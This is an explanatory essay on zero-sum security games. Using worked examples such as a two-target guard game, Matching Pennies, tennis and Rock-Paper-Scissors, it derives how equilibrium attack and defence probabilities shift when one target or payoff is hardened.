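# How an attacker's choices change when defences are hardened in zero-sum security games

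## Zero-sum games, randomised play and the meaning of hardening

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between an attacker, who chooses what to attack, and a defender, who has too few guards to protect everything. The model includes only each side's options and what each combination of choices is worth, so the attacker may be a burglar, an army or a computer intruder.

Suppose that a defender has two targets to protect and strengthens one of them, say by fitting a better lock. The attacker may not attack that target less as a result, because the defender may now want to post the guard somewhere else, and an attacker who expects that will choose differently too. Most people would predict fewer attacks on the strengthened target, since it has become a worse prospect and the other has not changed, but this assumes that the defender leaves the guard's assignment as it was. Working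 out what both sides will do takes a little game theory.

### The payoff table

We use the same small example throughout. The attacker picks one of two targets. The defender sends a single guard to one of them, and neither player sees the other's choice before choosing. Attacking target 1 gives the attacker a payoff of 10 if the target is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. Target 2 is worth less, but the guard protects it less well, so attacking it gives a payoff of 6 if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded.

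| | Guard at target 1 | Guard at target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack target 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Attack target 2 | 6 | 2 |

In this payoff table, each row is an option for the attacker, each column is an option for the defender, and each cell gives the attacker's payoff for that pair of choices. The game is zero-sum, meaning the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so each cell needs only one number, which the defender wants to be low.

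Games of this form are old teaching examples. In one on the website Egwald, Colonel Sotto attacks one of two cities, worth 10 and 5, and Colonel Blotto defends one of them. Sotto gains nothing by attacking a defended city. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) includes an exercise with one plane, one anti-aircraft gun and three targets of different value.

The payoffs need not be money. When outcomes depend on chance, players have to compare gambles, and game theory usually assumes they rank them by expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, explains that this assumption allows for any attitude to risk, because the payoff numbers can be spaced to reflect it. He also reports that a significant fraction of experimental subjects, asked about hypothetical lotteries worth millions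 of dollars, state preferences that no such numbers can represent, but he keeps the assumption, as most of game theory does.

A game is zero-sum only if the players' preferences are opposed over gambles as well as over outcomes. Suppose an attacker ranks a large breach above a small one and a small one above none, and a defender ranks them the other way round. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that two such players might both prefer the middle outcome for certain to a coin toss between the extremes. The game is then not zero-sum, because the players agree about that gamble.

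### Saddle points, mixed strategies and the value

A pure strategy is a single option chosen for certain. In the two-target game, no pair of pure strategies is stable. If the guard always stands at target 1, the attacker does best by attacking target 2, which yields 6. The defender would then prefer to move the guard to target 2, which cuts the loss to 2. But this leaves target 1 unguarded and worth 10, so the attacker switches to it, the guard follows, and the cycle repeats.

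Some games have a stable outcome without randomised play. With different payoffs, for example, attacking target 1 might yield 3 if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded, while attacking target 2 yields 6 and 4. The attacker should then always attack target 2, because even when guarded it yields more than target 1 ever does, and the defender should always guard it. The resulting payoff of 4 is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. Game theorists call such a cell a saddle point, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

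The original table has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If both players are limited to pure strategies, the attacker can guarantee a gain of only 2, by always attacking target 2, and the defender can limit the loss to 6, by always guarding target 1. The outcome between these two values depends on which player better predicts the other's choice.

Randomising closes the gap between the payoff one player can guarantee and the payoff the other can hold them to. A mixed strategy is a rule that picks among a player's options with fixed probabilities, such as "attack target 1 one time in three". A pure strategy is the special case in which one option has probability 1. The undated teaching page *Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games and Mixed Strategies* gives an example in which the row player's payoffs are 3 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 4 in the bottom row. With pure strategies, the row player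 can guarantee 2 and the column player can hold the row player to 3. If the row player instead picks the top row three quarters of the time, the expected payoff is 2.5 whichever column the other player picks. The column player can hold the expected payoff to the same 2.5 by picking each column half the time.

The value of a security game is the expected payoff that the attacker can guarantee and that the defender can prevent the attacker from exceeding. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928) proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, establishes that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has such a value. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states that in any such game the largest minimum expected gain of one player equals the smallest maximum expected loss of the other, and that each player has a mixed strategy that achieves it.

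When both players use strategies of this kind, neither can do better by changing alone, and the pair is an equilibrium.

### The indifference condition

To find the equilibrium probabilities, we use the fact that a randomising player's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs from each option against the opponent's strategy. If one option in the mix brought less than another, the player could raise the average by shifting probability to the better one. So in equilibrium, every option a player uses must bring the same expected payoff, and no unused option may bring more. Osborne proves that, conversely, any pair of strategies that meets these requirements for both players is an equilibrium.

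The requirement of equal payoffs is called the indifference condition. It applies only to the options that a player uses with positive probability, which make up the support of that player's strategy. In Egwald's game between two colonels, Blotto and Sotto, the condition gives a value of 10/3, with Blotto defending the city worth 10 two thirds of the time. If a third city worth 3 is added, Sotto could take it unopposed every time and still get less than 10/3, so he never attacks it and Blotto never defends it. The third city is therefore outside both supports. In the two-target game, both players use both of their options, so the equilibrium is fully mixed.

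Each player's equilibrium probabilities follow from the opponent's payoffs, which readers tend to find strange. Whether the attacker is indifferent between targets depends on how often the defender guards each one, so the attacker's indifference condition is an equation in the attacker's payoffs whose unknown is the *defender's* probability. Likewise, the defender's payoffs determine how often the attacker attacks each target.

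### Solving the two-target game

Let q be the probability that the guard is at target 1. An attack on target 1 succeeds only when the guard is away, so its expected payoff is

0 × q + 10 × (1 − q) = 10 − 10q.

An attack on target 2 brings 6 when the guard is at target 1 and 2 otherwise:

6 × q + 2 × (1 − q) = 2 + 4q.

The attacker is indifferent when the two expected payoffs are equal. Setting 10 − 10q = 2 + 4q gives 14q = 8, so q = 4/7, and the defender guards target 1 with probability 4/7 and target 2 with probability 3/7. Either attack then has an expected payoff of 10 × 3/7 = 30/7, or about 4.29.

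Now let p be the probability that the attacker attacks target 1. With the guard at target 1, the defender's expected loss is

0 × p + 6 × (1 − p) = 6 − 6p.

With the guard at target 2 it is

10 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 8p.

The defender is indifferent when 6 − 6p = 2 + 8p, which gives p = 2/7. The attacker therefore attacks target 1 with probability 2/7 and target 2 with probability 5/7. The defender's expected loss is 6 × 5/7 = 30/7 wherever the guard stands. This equals the attacker's expected gain, as it must in a zero-sum game, and is the value of the game. It lies between the gain of 2 that the attacker can guarantee with a pure strategy and the loss of 6 that the defender can avoid exceeding with one.

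We can check this result by multiplying out the whole table. The players choose independently, so the probability of each cell is the product of the two players' probabilities. An attack on target 1 contributes 10 × 2/7 × 3/7 = 60/49 when the guard is away. An attack on target 2 contributes 6 × 5/7 × 4/7 = 120/49 when the guard is away and 2 × 5/7 × 3/7 = 30/49 when it is there. The sum is 210/49, which is 30/7 again.

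The attacker goes to the richer target, target 1, less than a third of the time because the guard makes more difference there. The guard effect is the attacker's payoff at a target when it is unguarded minus the payoff when it is guarded. It is 10 at target 1 and 4 at target 2, so having the guard at the attacked target saves the defender 10 or 4 respectively. The defender is indifferent between the two posts only if 10p = 4(1 − p), which is the equation for p in another form. If p were any higher, the defender would always guard target 1.

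### A consistency condition, not a motive

The indifference condition picks out the probabilities at which neither player has a reason to change. The attacker has no interest in keeping the defender indifferent and does not choose 2/7 for that purpose. Osborne states explicitly that the theory does not have players "consciously choose their strategies with this goal in mind".

Other probabilities fail that test. Suppose the attacker attacks each target half the time. The defender's expected loss is then 3 with the guard at target 1 and 6 with the guard at target 2, so the defender keeps the guard at target 1. But if the guard is always at target 1, the attacker should attack only target 2. Similarly, if the guard is at target 1 only half the time, the attacker gains an average of 5 from attacking target 1 and 4 from attacking target 2, so the attacker always attacks target 1.

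Against a defender who guards target 1 with probability exactly 4/7, every attacking strategy has an expected payoff of 30/7, including always attacking target 1. Osborne concedes that players in a mixed equilibrium have no positive incentive to keep to their probabilities, although they have no incentive to change them either. In a zero-sum game, however, players have another reason to adopt them. An attacker who attacks target 1 with probability 2/7 expects 30/7 whatever the defender does, and no other mix guarantees as much. A cautious attacker who fears being outguessed could choose it for that reason alone. Although the attacker chooses this mix to protect their own payoff, it also makes the defender indifferent, because each player's gain is the other's loss.

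### What the probabilities describe

Few burglars deliberately randomise their choices, so game theorists have offered several interpretations of a mixed strategy. Open Yale Courses' *Mixed strategies in baseball, dating and paying your taxes* (2008) develops three of them and includes anti-terrorism strategy among its settings.

The literal reading of a mixed strategy is that players deliberately randomise. Osborne and Rubinstein mention poker players who bluff at random and governments that audit taxpayers at random, but they doubt that equilibrium explains why they do so. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know its audit policy, because the policy is meant to influence them, and the authority is not indifferent between audit rates.

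Alternatively, the probabilities may describe what the opponent believes. The attacker attacks one target, and 2/7 is the probability the defender assigns to its being target 1. Osborne and Rubinstein object that the theory then predicts very little about behaviour. It predicts only that each player will choose an action that is best given those beliefs, and in the two-target game attacking either target meets that condition.

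On the population reading, nobody needs to randomise. There are many attackers, two sevenths of whom always attack target 1 while the rest always attack target 2, and the defender faces one drawn at random. Osborne shows that this is equivalent to a single attacker who randomises, because the probability of an attack on target 1 in any one encounter is two sevenths in both cases.

Osborne and Rubinstein raise another possibility, that each player acts on a private circumstance the model omits, such as a mood. They find this explanation fragile, because if a manager's decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium.

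All the interpretations share the same mathematics, but they differ in what would count as evidence. A single attack cannot show the probability that a target will be attacked, so detecting a shift towards or away from a target requires many attacks, either by one attacker over time or by a population of attackers.

### Hardening, attack share and total effort

Two terms in the opening question still need definitions, and one is "strengthens". From here on, strengthening or hardening a target means changing it in any way that lowers the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it, assuming the defender guards each target with the same probability as before. The change can lower the attacker's payoff when the target is unguarded, when it is guarded, or both.

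The other is "attack it less", which could refer to either the attack share or the number of attacks. The attack share is the probability that an attack goes to a given target or, over many attacks, the fraction that go there. In the example, the attack share of target 1 is 2/7. The number of attacks also depends on total effort, meaning the resources the attacker puts into attacking all targets. An attacker who mounts 70 attacks a year at these shares directs 20 of them at target 1. If the attacker cut back to 35 a year and divided them as before, target 1 would suffer 10, but its attack share would still be 2/7.

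The two-target game assumes that an attack will happen, so changing the payoffs can alter how attacks divide between the targets but not how many there are. In this model, the opening question is whether p rises or falls from 2/7 when the defender hardens target 1. The attacker is indifferent at first, so if the defender guarded the targets as before, even a slight hardening would send every attack to target 2. A defender who expected this would have no reason to keep guarding them that way.

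## Raising one payoff in a two-by-two game

Hardening a target lowers at least one of the numbers in its row of the payoff table. To predict the attacker's response, we need to know how the equilibrium moves when only one number changes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked through small examples of this in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which set out zero-sum games at length. In their examples, a player who stands to win more from an option may use it less.

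### Matching Pennies with a larger prize

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails in secret. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. Von Neumann and Morgenstern varied these stakes, and Sakai (2022), in *The Games of Matching Pennies and of Stone, Paper, Scissors*, reworks their versions. In the standard game, each player picks heads half the time and the value is 0. If a match on heads pays the matcher 2 instead of 1, the value rises to 1/5, and both players pick heads with probability only 2/5, even though heads looks like a better bet for the matcher than before.

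Sakai calculates these probabilities with a shortcut. The matcher's payoffs from heads are 2 and −1, which differ by 3, and the payoffs from tails are −1 and 1, which differ by 2. Each option's probability is the *other* option's difference divided by the sum of both differences, so heads has probability 2/5 and tails 3/5.

The shortcut is another form of the indifference condition, and the differences of 3 and 2 correspond to the guard effects in the two-target game. Answering heads correctly now saves the opponent more than answering tails correctly, so the player must choose heads less often for the opponent to be willing to randomise.

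The same calculation works for any prize x above −1. The matcher's payoffs from heads differ by x + 1 and those from tails by 2, so the matcher picks heads with probability 2/(x + 3). The opponent picks heads with the same probability, and the value of the game is (x − 1)/(x + 3).

| Prize for matching on heads | Probability of heads, for each player | Value to the matcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
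| 2 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 17 | 1/10 | 4/5 |

With a prize of 17, both players choose heads in only one round in a hundred. The value never reaches 1 however large the prize grows, because an opponent who always picks tails loses at most 1.

### The formulas for any two-by-two game

Write the row player's payoffs as letters:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | a | b |
| Row 2 | c | d |

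Suppose that the row player's payoffs b and c are each larger than both a and d. Every two-by-two game without a saddle point has this form, if necessary after swapping the columns. In the two-target game, b and c are the attacker's payoffs at an unguarded target (10 and 6), and a and d are the payoffs at a guarded one (0 and 2).

Let p be the probability of row 1. The column player is indifferent between the columns when

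ap + c(1 − p) = bp + d(1 − p),

which rearranges to

p(b − a) = (1 − p)(c − d).

Let q be the probability of column 1. The row player is indifferent between the rows when

aq + b(1 − q) = cq + d(1 − q),

which rearranges to

q(c − a) = (1 − q)(b − d).

With D standing for b + c − a − d, the solutions are

p = (c − d)/D and q = (b − d)/D,

and the value is (bc − ad)/D. For the two-target game, D is 14, so p = 4/14 = 2/7, q = 8/14 = 4/7 and the value is 60/14 = 30/7, as before.

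The equation for p shows the effect of changing one payoff. Raising b widens the gap between the two payoffs in row 1, so p must fall to keep the two sides equal. Raising a narrows that gap, so p must rise. The columns work the same way. Raising b widens the gap in column 2 and makes that column less likely, while raising a narrows the gap in column 1 and makes that column more likely.

| Payoff raised | Row player's view of the cell | Effect on its row and its column |
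|---|---|---|
| a | Bad | Row 1 and column 1 both become more likely |
| b | Good | Row 1 and column 2 both become less likely |
| c | Good | Row 2 and column 1 both become less likely |
| d | Bad | Row 2 and column 2 both become more likely |

So raising the payoff in a cell where the row player does well makes the players less likely to choose that cell's row and column. Raising the payoff in a cell where the row player does badly makes them more likely to choose its row and column. Lowering a payoff has the opposite effects.

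The two probabilities also change in the same proportion. The probability of row 1 is (c − d)/D and the probability of column 2 is (c − a)/D, so b affects each only through D. If b rises by t, both are multiplied by D/(D + t). In Matching Pennies, doubling the prize for heads raises D from 4 to 5, and both players' probability of heads falls to four fifths of what it was.

Both players' probabilities change because each number in a zero-sum table represents two payoffs. Raising b gives the row player more and the column player less, and each player's probabilities depend on the *opponent's* payoffs. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, considers a change in the row player's payoff alone. In that case, only the column player's probabilities change, as long as the same options remain in use.

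### The case that the usual summary omits

The observation often appears in a shorter form. *Comparative statics of mixed-strategy equilibria in noncooperative two-person games* (Crawford and Smallwood, 1984) extends the idea to larger tables, and the MaRDI portal's review of the paper credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with observing that raising a payoff "causes each player to play the associated pure strategy with lower probability". This is right for the cells where the row player does well, but raising a payoff in either of the other two cells causes each player to play the associated strategy with higher probability.

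Von Neumann and Morgenstern's third version of Matching Pennies, as Sakai reports it, changes one of those other cells. A match on heads still pays the matcher 2, but a matcher who picks heads and fails to match loses 3 instead of 1. The matcher's probability of heads drops from 2/5 to 2/7. (Sakai's text gives 4/7 in one place, but the 2/7 in his worked table is correct.) The opponent's probability of tails drops from 3/5 to 3/7.

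Reversing this change raises the payoff and makes its row and column more likely. If the loss of 3 shrinks to a loss of 1, the matcher picks heads more often, and the opponent picks tails more often even though tails has become a less effective answer to heads. Both probabilities grow by a factor of 7/5. Someone who knew only the short summary would predict the wrong direction for both players.

### A tennis player improves one stroke

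Open Yale Courses teaches this material with tennis, which is a good example because it is easy to see what "improving" means. One player, the volleyer, has come to the net. The other, the passer, tries to hit the ball past the volleyer's backhand or forehand side. The volleyer has to start moving before seeing where the ball is going. The entries below are illustrative percentages of points the passer wins.

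| | Volleyer covers backhand | Volleyer covers forehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pass to backhand side | 50 | 80 |
| Pass to forehand side | 90 | 20 |

The volleyer wins the remaining points, so we can solve the game as zero-sum. D is 80 + 90 − 50 − 20 = 100. The passer goes to the backhand side with probability 70/100 = 0.7, and the volleyer covers that side with probability 60/100 = 0.6. The passer wins 62 per cent of the points and the volleyer 38 per cent.

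Now the volleyer improves the backhand volley. When the passer hits to the backhand side and the volleyer is covering it, the passer wins only 30 per cent of the points instead of 50. D becomes 120. As expected, the passer goes to the backhand side less often, with probability 70/120, or about 0.583. The volleyer also covers that side less often, with probability 60/120 = 0.5, despite the better backhand.

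Practising recovery from a wrong guess has the opposite effect. Suppose the volleyer does this and leaves the backhand volley unchanged. When the volleyer has moved to cover the forehand, a pass to the backhand side now wins 60 per cent of the points instead of 80. D becomes 60 + 90 − 50 − 20 = 80. The passer now goes to the backhand side with probability 70/80 = 0.875, up from 0.7, and the volleyer covers the forehand side half the time, up from 0.4.

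In both cases the volleyer gets better at handling balls to the backhand side, by 20 percentage points in one cell of the table. The passer then hits to that side less often if the volley has improved, but more often if the recovery has improved. The same issue arises when a target is hardened, because hardening can lower the attacker's payoff either when the target is guarded or when it is unguarded.

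These calculations describe equilibrium play, but professionals may not behave this way. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* rejects one of the theory's main predictions for professional players' serves.

### Direct and strategic effects

A player should use a stroke more when it improves, provided the opponent does not react. The direct effect of a change is how it alters a player's choice while the opponent's strategy stays fixed. The strategic effect is the further change in that choice once the opponent adjusts.

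If the volleyer's backhand improves but the passer still hits to that side with the old probability of 0.7, a volleyer who covers the backhand side wins 70 per cent of the passes that go there and 10 per cent of those to the forehand side, or 52 per cent overall. Covering the forehand side wins 38 per cent, so the volleyer should cover the backhand side every time. The direct effect therefore raises the probability of covering the backhand side from 0.6 to 1. But the passer would respond by hitting everything to the forehand side, where the volleyer would then win only one point in ten. When both have adjusted, the volleyer covers the backhand side with probability 0.5. The strategic effect is a fall of 0.5, which more than cancels the direct effect of 0.4.

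For the passer, the strategic effect only partly offsets the direct effect. If the volleyer still covered the backhand side with probability 0.6, a pass there would win 50 per cent of the points and a pass to the forehand side 62 per cent, so the passer would never pass to the backhand side. The direct effect therefore lowers the probability of a pass to the backhand side from 0.7 to 0, and the strategic effect raises it to 0.583.

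A player in a fully mixed equilibrium starts out indifferent between their actions, so the direct effect always moves the probability of each action to 0 or 1. The direct effect alone is therefore a poor guide to the size of the final change.

Reasoning from the direct effect also gets the direction wrong for exactly one of the two players. Raising a payoff in the table gives the row player a direct reason to use that row more, and the column player a direct reason to use that column less. But the probabilities of that row and that column rise or fall together, so one player must move against the direct effect. It is whichever player the cell favours. In tennis, the improved volley changes a cell that favours the volleyer, so the volleyer moves the unexpected way. The improved recovery changes a cell that favours the passer, so the passer plays the shot to the backhand side more, even though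 it has got worse.

### Whether the improvement was worth making

The winter of practice raises the volleyer's share of points won from 38 to 45 per cent, even though the volleyer ends up covering the backhand side less.

Improving the backhand also helps the volleyer on the forehand side. Before the practice, the volleyer won 38 per cent of passes to either side, and afterwards wins 45 per cent. The forehand payoffs in the table have not changed. The volleyer does better there only by covering that side more often, which is possible because the stronger backhand needs less cover.

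The volleyer gains from the new stroke only by covering the backhand side less often. A volleyer who kept covering it with probability 0.6 would face a passer who hit every ball to the forehand side, and would win the same 38 per cent as before. Covering it more often, to make use of the new stroke, would lower that figure against a passer who noticed.

The improvement is worth exactly the change in the improved cell multiplied by the probability that play reaches that cell when the passer keeps the old mix and the volleyer uses the new one. With the old percentages, this combination gives the passer the old value, because the old mix wins 62 per cent whatever the volleyer does. With the new percentages, it gives the passer the new value, because the volleyer's new mix holds every pass to 55 per cent. The old and new tables differ only in that cell, by 20 points, and play reaches it with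 probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the values differ by 20 × 0.35 = 7 points.

If both equilibria are fully mixed, the same reasoning shows that the gain from changing any one cell is the size of the change times the old probability of the row times the new probability of the column. Improving the recovery from a wrong guess therefore also gains 20 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 7 points. The two kinds of practice help the volleyer equally, although they shift the passer's choices in opposite directions, so how often the opponent attacks the improved side is a bad measure of whether the improvement worked.

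### Where the rule stops

The sign rule holds only while both players keep using both options, and the change at the boundary can be abrupt. In Matching Pennies, if the prize for matching on heads shrinks to 0, the matcher picks heads with probability 2/3. If it falls to −0.9, which is almost as bad as failing to match, the probability rises to 2/2.1, or about 95 per cent. Heads is still a reasonable choice because the opponent also chooses heads about 95 per cent of the time, so a matcher who switched to tails would usually lose 1.

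Once the prize falls below −1, tails is better for the matcher whatever the opponent does. The table then has a saddle point, and the matcher's probability of heads drops from nearly 1 to 0. Making an option steadily worse can therefore increase its use until the player stops using it.

The rule also assumes that players rank gambles by expected payoff. Crawford drops this assumption. Some people dislike randomising, and would rather have either of two things they value equally than a coin toss between them. If both players are like this, Crawford reinterprets the equilibrium probabilities as each player's beliefs about the other, and finds that these beliefs respond to a changed payoff in ways that bear "at least a family resemblance" to the standard responses. Other people like randomising. For them the standard predictions can fail, because a change in a player's own payoff can change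 that player's own probabilities, and the direction of the response is no longer certain.

Neither type is rare. Crawford cites an experiment by Coombs and Huang, who asked people to rank two lotteries and a random mixture of them. Forty-five per cent of the rankings were inconsistent with expected payoff, and 59 per cent of those fitted a taste for randomising. In the later experiments he reviews, the violations split about equally between the two types.

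## The general principle in games with more strategies

In a two-by-two game, the effect of raising a payoff depends on whether its cell is good or bad for the row player. Most attackers have more than two options, so we need to know whether this rule holds in larger tables. Crawford and Smallwood's *Comparative statics of mixed-strategy equilibria in noncooperative two-person games* sets out to identify the general principle behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's observation and to establish that it holds for larger zero-sum tables. Crawford later referred to two systems of equations in that paper, one for each player, which characterise a fully mixed equilibrium.

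Solving equations of this kind gives an exact formula for the effect of changing one payoff. As in two-by-two games, the probabilities of the changed cell's row and column rise or fall together, in the same proportion. But in a larger table, knowing that the cell is good for the row player is no longer enough to tell whether they rise or fall.

### Solving a larger table

Suppose that each player has n options. Write A for the payoff table and Aᵢⱼ for the row player's payoff when row i meets column j. The row player picks row i with probability pᵢ, the column player picks column j with probability qⱼ, and the value is v. In a fully mixed equilibrium, the indifference conditions are

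Aᵢ₁q₁ + … + Aᵢₙqₙ = v for every row i,

p₁A₁ⱼ + … + pₙAₙⱼ = v for every column j.

The left-hand sides are what we get by multiplying the table by a list of probabilities. The inverse of A, written B here, is the table that undoes this multiplication. Applying it to both sets of equations gives

qⱼ = v × (the sum of row j of B),

pᵢ = v × (the sum of column i of B).

The inverse swaps the roles of rows and columns, so column i of B corresponds to row i of A. The probabilities add up to 1, so v is 1 divided by the sum of all the entries of B.

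In the two-target game, the top row of B is −1/30 and 1/6, and the bottom row is 1/10 and 0. These four numbers add up to 7/30, so the value is 30/7. The left column adds up to 1/15, and 1/15 × 30/7 = 2/7, the attack share of target 1 that we found before.

The calculation requires the table to have an inverse and the game's value to be nonzero. If the fully mixed equilibrium is the only equilibrium, adding a suitable constant to every entry always satisfies both requirements. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (2023) notes that adding a constant to every entry does not alter the game strategically. It raises the value by that constant and leaves both players' probabilities unchanged.

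### The effect of changing one cell

Now raise Aᵢⱼ by an amount t, and mark the new equilibrium with a prime. Assume that both players still use all their options.

The argument that gave the worth of the tennis player's practice works for a table of any size. The value changes by t times the probability that play reaches the cell when the row player keeps the old mix and the column player uses the new one, so

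v′ = v + t pᵢq′ⱼ.

For a very small t, the value therefore changes at the rate pᵢqⱼ, the probability that play reaches the cell.

To find the new probabilities, take the row player's new mix back to the old table. Every column there yields v′ except column j, which yields v′ − t p′ᵢ because the old payoff in the cell was lower. Applying B gives

p′ᵢ = (v′/v) pᵢ − t p′ᵢ Bⱼᵢ.

The same steps for the column player give

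q′ⱼ = (v′/v) qⱼ − t q′ⱼ Bⱼᵢ.

The two equations have the same form, so the change multiplies pᵢ and qⱼ by the same factor. Call that factor m. Then v′ = v + t pᵢqⱼm, and substituting this into either equation gives

m = 1/(1 − rt), where r = pᵢqⱼ/v − Bⱼᵢ.

The number r is the initial proportional rate at which both probabilities change as the payoff rises. If r is 0.2, raising the payoff by 0.01 raises each probability by about 0.2 per cent of its current value. Since r does not depend on t, a large increase moves the probabilities in the same direction as a small one, as long as every option stays in use.

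In the two-target game, r is −1/14 for the attacker's payoff at target 1 when it is unguarded and +1/14 for the payoff when it is guarded. The 14 is D from the two-by-two formulas, and m is D/(D + t) from the same formulas.

### Every row contains both directions

Each cell in row i has its own r. Adding them up along the row gives

(pᵢ/v)(q₁ + … + qₙ) − (the sum of column i of B) = pᵢ/v − pᵢ/v = 0.

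If raising one payoff in a row makes that row less likely, raising some other payoff in the same row must make it more likely. The rates in a row cannot all be zero either. If they were, column i of B would be a multiple of the column player's mix. Multiplying A by that mix gives the same number in every row, but multiplying A by column i of B, its inverse, must give 1 in row i and 0 in the others. The same argument applies to each column.

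The short version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's observation, that raising a payoff makes its row and column less likely, is false for at least one cell in a table of any size. But at every cell, the row and column become more likely or less likely together. As in a two-by-two game, exactly one player therefore moves against the direct effect whenever the probabilities change.

The formula also covers changes to several payoffs in one row. If the payoffs in row i rise by d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ, and their rates are r₁ to rₙ, then pᵢ becomes

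pᵢ/(1 − r₁d₁ − r₂d₂ − … − rₙdₙ).

Because the rates add up to zero, an equal increase in every cell of the row leaves pᵢ unchanged. pᵢ can change only if the increase differs between cells.

### Rock, Paper, Scissors

The usual payoffs are 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

| | Opponent plays Rock | Opponent plays Paper | Opponent plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
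| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. To use the formula, we add 1 to every entry of the payoff matrix, which makes the value 1. The entries of the inverse matrix that correspond to Rock's row are then 1/9 for the draw, −2/9 for the loss to Paper and 4/9 for the win over Scissors. Subtracting each of these from pᵢqⱼ/v, which is 1/9 in every cell, gives r values of 0, 1/3 and −1/3.

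If Rock's win over Scissors pays 2 instead of 1, the formula gives Rock a probability of (1/3)/(1 + 1/3) = 1/4. If instead Rock loses only half a point to Paper, its probability is (1/3)/(1 − 1/6) = 2/5. Improving the draw does not change Rock's probability. The full solutions for each change made separately are as follows.

| Change to Rock's row | Row player's Rock, Paper, Scissors | Opponent's Rock, Paper, Scissors | Value |
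|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| Win over Scissors pays 2 | 1/4, 5/12, 1/3 | 1/3, 5/12, 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Draw with Rock pays 1 | 1/3, 2/9, 4/9 | 1/3, 4/9, 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Loss to Paper costs 1/2 | 2/5, 1/3, 4/15 | 1/3, 2/5, 4/15 | 1/15 |

All three changes make Rock better for the row player and raise the value of the game. But the row player uses Rock less after one change, more after another and just as often as before after the third.

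When a win over Scissors pays the row player more, the opponent loses more by playing Scissors than by playing anything else if the row player keeps the same mix, and would stop playing it. To make the opponent willing to use all three options again, the row player must do worse against Scissors by playing Rock, which beats it, less often and Paper, which loses to it, more often. The row player still plays Scissors with probability 1/3.

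The other two changes work in the same way. When the loss to Paper is smaller, the opponent's Paper becomes too weak, so the row player shifts from Scissors, which beats Paper, to Rock, which loses to it. When the payoff from the draw is higher, the opponent's Rock becomes too weak, so the row player shifts from Paper to Scissors and plays Rock as often as before.

The effects of two improvements to a strategy can also cancel. Suppose Rock's payoff rises from 1 to 2 against Scissors and from −1 to 0 against Paper. The row player still picks Rock exactly one third of the time, because the two increases are the same size and change the probability of Rock at equal and opposite rates.

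### Why a good cell is not enough

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, increasing the payoff when Rock wins makes players less likely to choose it, and reducing the loss when Rock loses makes them more likely to, as the two-by-two rule suggests. The rule does not hold in a well-known version with five options. In that version, Rock beats Scissors and Lizard, Paper beats Rock and Spock, Scissors beats Paper and Lizard, Lizard beats Paper and Spock, and Spock beats Rock and Scissors. With the usual payoffs, both players choose each option a fifth of the time.

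Rock now has two wins, and raising them has opposite effects. The table gives the row player's probabilities in per cent.

| Change | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Lizard | Spock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rock's win over Scissors pays 2 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Rock's win over Lizard pays 2 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 20 | 27.5 |

In the middle line, the row player's expected payoff is 0.05 against each of the opponent's five options. The opponent's probability of playing Scissors also rises from 20 to 25 per cent, even though Scissors now loses twice as much to Rock.

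As before, the opponent's Scissors has become too weak, so the row player has to do worse against it. Rock and Spock both beat Scissors here, and the row player gives up Spock and keeps Rock. Moving probability from Spock to Paper lowers the payoff against Scissors, but it also raises the payoff against Paper and Spock. The row player must correct this with a second adjustment, moving some probability from Lizard, which beats both, to Rock, which loses to both.

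Softening Rock's losses can also change its probability in either direction. Rock becomes more likely when its loss to Paper is softened, but less likely when its loss to Spock is. The values of r for Rock's row are 0.2 against Scissors, −0.6 against Lizard, 0.6 against Paper, −0.2 against Spock and 0 for the draw, and they add up to zero, as they must. Predicting the direction of the change in a game with many options requires solving the whole game, because r depends on every payoff in the table.

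### Adding the same amount to a whole row

Suppose the row player receives a bonus of t for choosing row i, whatever the opponent does. This adds t to every cell in the row. In every zero-sum game, including games that are not fully mixed, this change never makes the player less likely to choose that row.

To prove this, let g(p) be the row player's lowest expected payoff from a mix p in the original game, over all the opponent's options. The bonus adds t pᵢ to the expected payoff whatever the opponent does. The row player therefore picks the mix that maximises g(p) + t pᵢ, and this maximum is the value of the game with the bonus.

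For any one mix p, g(p) + t pᵢ is a straight line in t with slope pᵢ. The value at each t is the height of the highest of these lines. As t grows, only a steeper line can overtake the highest one, so the value is a convex function of t, meaning its slope never decreases. That slope is the probability of row i, so the probability never decreases either.

While the equilibrium remains fully mixed, the row player's probability of choosing the row with the bonus does not change. The bonus raises the row player's expected payoff by the same amount, t pᵢ, in every column, so the column player remains indifferent between the columns without any change in the row player's mix. The column player's mix does change, because it must now make the row player indifferent between a row with a bonus and rows without one.

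In Rock, Paper, Scissors, suppose the row player gets a bonus of t for playing Rock, or a penalty if t is negative.

| Bonus t for playing Rock | Row player's probability of Rock | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 1/3 | t/3 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 2/3 | (2t − 1)/3 |
| Above 2 | 1 | t − 1 |

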